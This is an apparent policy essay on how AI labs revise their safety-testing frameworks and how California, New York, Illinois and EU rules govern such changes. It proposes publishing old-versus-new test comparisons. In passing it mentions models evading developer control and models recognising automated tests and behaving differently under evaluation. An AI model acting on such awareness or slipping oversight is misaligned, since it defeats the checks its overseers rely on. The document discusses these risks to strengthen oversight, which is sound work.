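The best argument for letting a lab's promise to pause lapse when rivals are close is that a pause by one lab may achieve little. If its rivals are at the same level and carry on, one of them will develop the dangerous capability a few months later anyway, and that company may do less testing. The lab that paused would also have less money for safety research and less influence over the industry's rules. But the promise would then lapse just when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Every lab can use the same argument, and each judges for itself how far ahead it is.

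A change to safety testing rules is easier to examine than most because a lab keeps its old test results. It can apply both sets of rules to every model it has released and list the decisions that would have differed. Suppose the old rules would have delayed three of 12 models and the new ones only one of those three. The lab could then publish which safeguards the other two lacked on their release dates, and what happened afterwards. If both sets of rules lead to the same decisions, the change has not reduced safety so far, though it may do so with later and more dangerous models.

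Such a replay would miss any effect of the rule change on the lab's behaviour. Engineers have a stronger reason to finish a safeguard on time if they expect its absence to stop a launch than if they expect only a critical paragraph in a Risk Report. The same problem arises with factories that turn off their filters when they know nobody is checking.

### New rules after the incidents of July 2026

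OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework again. The framework dates largely from 2023, and OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing its thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company said it was monitoring models throughout development, adding safeguards earlier, and using more computing power to understand how its systems reason and act. It denied that the changes were solely a response to the Hugging Face breach. Constantin reported that the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing needs.

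By November, OpenAI was describing separate protections for each stage of a model's life. *Managing frontier AI risk* lists three sets: isolated environments during research; alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use; and defences against misuse and misalignment after release.

These changes mostly add checks, so they are less likely than the 2025 changes to leave a danger unmonitored. They still need a record of what they catch, because a 20% overhead is large and someone will eventually propose reducing it. OpenAI could start logging now which incidents each monitor detects and which of those no other monitor detects. It could then estimate what it would miss if it switched one off.

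The timing of the rewrite shows that little binds a company to its own plans. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 1 September 2026 it gave Astra that rating, apparently while it was still rewriting the document. The April 2025 rules required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI therefore had to write that standard while the development of one of its own models depended on it.

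### Should the author of the rules judge the change?

Labs have a strong case for changing their tests often. A capability test can rule out a danger only while models fail it. Once every new model passes, the test flags all of them, so its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is zero. A law that required the replacement test to flag as many models would force labs to keep a useless test. Labs also know the most about how their models fail, and their tests can go out of date within months. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

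But the saturation argument applies only to tests that no longer distinguish more capable models from less capable ones. The persuasion test was still giving intermediate results when OpenAI dropped the category. Saturation also doesn't justify testing less often during training or removing the consequence of a bad result.

Critics object that the same company writes the rules, runs the tests and decides whether new rules are good enough. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without them. The board of directors can reverse a decision. Even if all these people are honest, they may share an interest in releasing the next model on time.

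*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined 12 companies' frameworks and found little independent oversight. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. The study also found that discretionary wording limits what a regulator can verify, and that companies leave many details for later. It predates Anthropic's rewrite, so it can't show whether the rewrite made these problems better or worse. Vague wording also makes changes hard to judge. If the old and new rules both promise "appropriate" tests, a lab could halve its testing and a regulator couldn't tell from the text.

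One clause in OpenAI's framework could also let standards gradually fall across the industry. If another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first judge that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must say so publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition makes the weaker company's safeguards the baseline, so OpenAI could relax its own further if that company did, which a fixed baseline would prevent.

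### What the American laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and update it at least once a year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but it doesn't prescribe the standards or methods. A developer that changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

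A company could satisfy the "justification" requirement with test results from both regimes, or with a paragraph about new priorities. California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a lab would need grounds to claim that its new tests were as sensitive as the old ones, though it could avoid needing them by not making the claim.

The 30-day deadline also makes it harder to compare the old and new tests, because a lab may explain a change up to 30 days after making it, when the old tests may already have stopped. A railway, by contrast, must give notice 30 days before it cuts track inspections, which leaves time to examine its earlier records.

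The California law does not cover persuasion, so a developer that tested only for the dangers it lists would not have to test for persuasion. The law defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. These include help with weapons of mass destruction, and cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model acting with little human oversight. The California State Assembly's analysis also lists a model evading the control of its developer or user.

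New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended in 2026, it closely follows California's law, including the duty to publish a changed framework and give reasons for the change. It also sets up a state office to assess developers and report every year. That office might ask for results from both the old and new tests, but the law doesn't require developers to provide them.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*. These audits should make it harder for a lab to publish one set of rules and follow another, but they are much less useful when the lab changes its rules. If a lab removes a danger from its framework in January and keeps its remaining commitments, an auditor in December will find no violations unless they also examine what the lab removed.

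All these laws penalise a company more readily for breaking its promises than for making weaker ones. Cautious lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague promises and to delete a test the company might not finish on time.

### "Similarly safe or safer" in Europe

The European Union has a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. At least every 12 months, a signatory must assess whether its safety framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. It must do this sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate or has not been followed. Each update needs a change log that explains how and why the framework changed, and the company must give the EU's AI Office the full text within five business days.

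The phrase "similarly safe or safer" applies to models, not to testing regimes. A developer may treat a new model as similarly safe or safer if it compares well with a reference model whose risks are already acceptable. The new model must not create materially different ways of causing serious harm. It must score no higher than the reference model on suitable light-weight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, because more capable models are usually more dangerous. The developer also must not know of any other difference that would materially increase the risk.

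This is a kind of non-inferiority test with a very small margin. It also gives some protection against drift, since a reference model must normally have been through the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code existed. A developer can't build a long chain in which each model is compared only with the last lightly tested one. But if the benchmarks can't detect a certain danger, two models may score the same even though one is much more dangerous.

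A model that qualifies may need less testing and no evaluation by outside experts. A lab can therefore use a comparison of models to justify less testing, without anyone having to compare the reduced testing with the full version. One check would be to fully assess a random sample of qualifying models anyway and publish how often this found something the benchmarks had missed.

The code's preamble recognises that developers may show equal or better safety outcomes by more efficient means, and says that others should then consider adopting those means. This encourages a lab to show such outcomes but doesn't require it to do so before changing its tests.

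### How OpenAI applies these duties

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European requirements. Under Section 7, the Safety Advisory Group, several department heads or the company's executives may propose an update, and the legal department oversees the process. Material updates go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for European compliance. OpenAI promises to publish the changes and its justifications within 30 days.

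The yearly assessment considers changes in the law, new capabilities, new safeguards, incidents elsewhere in the industry, and best practice. These are sensible reasons to revise a framework, but none measures how many dangerous capabilities the existing tests detect or miss. An assessor could consider all of them and recommend new tests without running the old and new tests on the same model.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the one that California's SB 53 requires, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. If OpenAI weakened only one of those extra practices, it may not have to publish a justification under SB 53. OpenAI has voluntarily promised to review the Preparedness Framework at least once a year.

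The legal framework covers persuasion again, under the name harmful manipulation, which includes election interference and influence operations. But OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and gives no table of risk levels like those for the other dangers, so there is no pre-release rating of the kind it gave GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI says monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing before it.

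### The AI rules beside the railway waiver

The American track-inspection waiver has many faults, but it asks for more evidence about a change than any of these AI rules does.

| | Baseline | Allowed loss of detection | Public data | Reversion trigger | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway waiver | Inspection records for the previous month; state of the track before the change | None stated | Defects, missed inspections and derailments, monthly | More than 2.0 geometry defects, or 0.1 severe ones, per 100 miles | The agency's inspectors and measuring vehicles |
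| California, SB 53 | None | None stated | Changed framework and justification | None | No regular audit |
| New York, RAISE Act | None | None stated | Changed framework and justification | None | State office |
| Illinois, SB 315 | None | None stated | Safety framework | None | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 |
| European code | None for testing rules; a reference model for some new models | None stated for testing rules | Summary of the framework, where needed | None | AI Office; outside evaluators for many models |

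The AI rules require a lab to explain the change, but none requires it to compare what its old and new tests detect. The railway waiver doesn't set a margin for detection either, and its trigger depends on what the new vehicles can measure. But it does require a railway to hand over numbers from before and after the change, which outsiders can at least use to challenge the company's account.

A reversion trigger would be harder to design for AI, since a lab can't usefully bring back last year's tests if every new model passes them. A lab could still set a trigger for a danger it has stopped tracking. For example, OpenAI could have promised to make persuasion a tracked category again if a model reached a stated score on a persuasion test, or if investigators found more than a stated number of influence operations that relied on its models.

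### Who would verify the labs' claims?

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published a long study of how to put SB 53 into practice. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes a division of labour in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, because they have most of the expertise. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims about the risks and how well the practices work.

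The study presents a transparency law as a way for lawmakers to gather evidence before they know which rules are needed. If they act too early, they may lock in bad rules, and if they wait for proof, people may be harmed first. The argument is persuasive, but changes in testing rules can damage the evidence. If a lab replaces its tests every year without any overlap, the state can't compare the results or tell whether the models are becoming more dangerous. Lawmakers therefore have good reason to require old and new tests to overlap.

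Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California's law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Carnegie's study is more favourable, but it also concludes that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models. One of the study's writers has since moved to Anthropic, another to the California Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers to OpenAI, all of which have a stake in the question.

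California may soon set baseline standards itself rather than leave them to the companies. Governor Newsom's recommendations, released on 18 November 2026, would also have independent testers check models during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). He had already ordered agencies to speed up two new laws, one on independent verification organisations and one on a register of AI auditors. The recommendations were not yet law when Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, urged people to support them before the legislature returned on 7 December.

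CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports a proposal for the state to license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, so that labs no longer pick their own. An employee of METR, which tests models for several labs, told a state hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. In the Gujarat pollution trial, auditors whom the factories did not choose or pay reported much more honestly, which suggests that this kind of independence could matter a great deal.

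State standards would also give every lab the same baseline, which a lab could not lower by editing its own framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposes minimum federal standards for published frameworks, with independent assurance that companies meet them. Anthropic's draft federal bill would require registered outside evaluators to review each large developer regularly, but it would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If a federal review replaced a stricter state one, someone would have to ask whether it protected people as well.

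Outside testers can't compare a lab's new testing rules with the old ones unless they have access to the old tests, the old models and the results that led the lab to make the change. Even a licensed auditor who sees only the new framework can't tell whether it works as well as the one it replaced.

### Comparisons that a lab could publish

The evidence a lab should have to provide depends on what it changes. If it tests less often during training, it can go back to its stored results from earlier training runs, remove the tests that the new schedule would skip, and report how much later it would have noticed each dangerous capability. This takes almost no extra work because the old schedule already produced every result the new one would use, as with the higher age limit for BSE testing.

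If a lab replaces expert testers with automated tests, it can run both on its next few models, including some with planted flaws, and keep the people running each method from seeing the other's results. It should decide beforehand how much worse the new tests may perform than the old ones, and allow a smaller gap for biological weapons than for dangers that are easier to contain after release. It would also need to report evaluation awareness (whether a model recognises that it is being tested) under both methods, because a model may recognise an automated test more easily than an expert's improvised questions.

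Dropping a danger from the list is the hardest change to justify with data, because the new regime produces no results for that danger. The lab can keep the old test and run it on one new model a year. Doing this for persuasion would have cost little compared with training a model, and the scores would have shown whether the reasons OpenAI gave in 2025 for dropping it still held in 2026.

Some results would be dangerous to publish in detail. A report that a new test misses a certain kind of weapons request could help someone exploit that gap. The lab could give the full comparison to a regulator or a licensed auditor and publish only the overall detection rates, the margin and whether the new regime met it.

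Most of this work has to start before the old rules end. California could make that possible with a small amendment requiring labs to give 30 days' notice of material changes, except for urgent changes that only add protection. A month is too short for a full trial but long enough to run two sets of automated tests on the same model.
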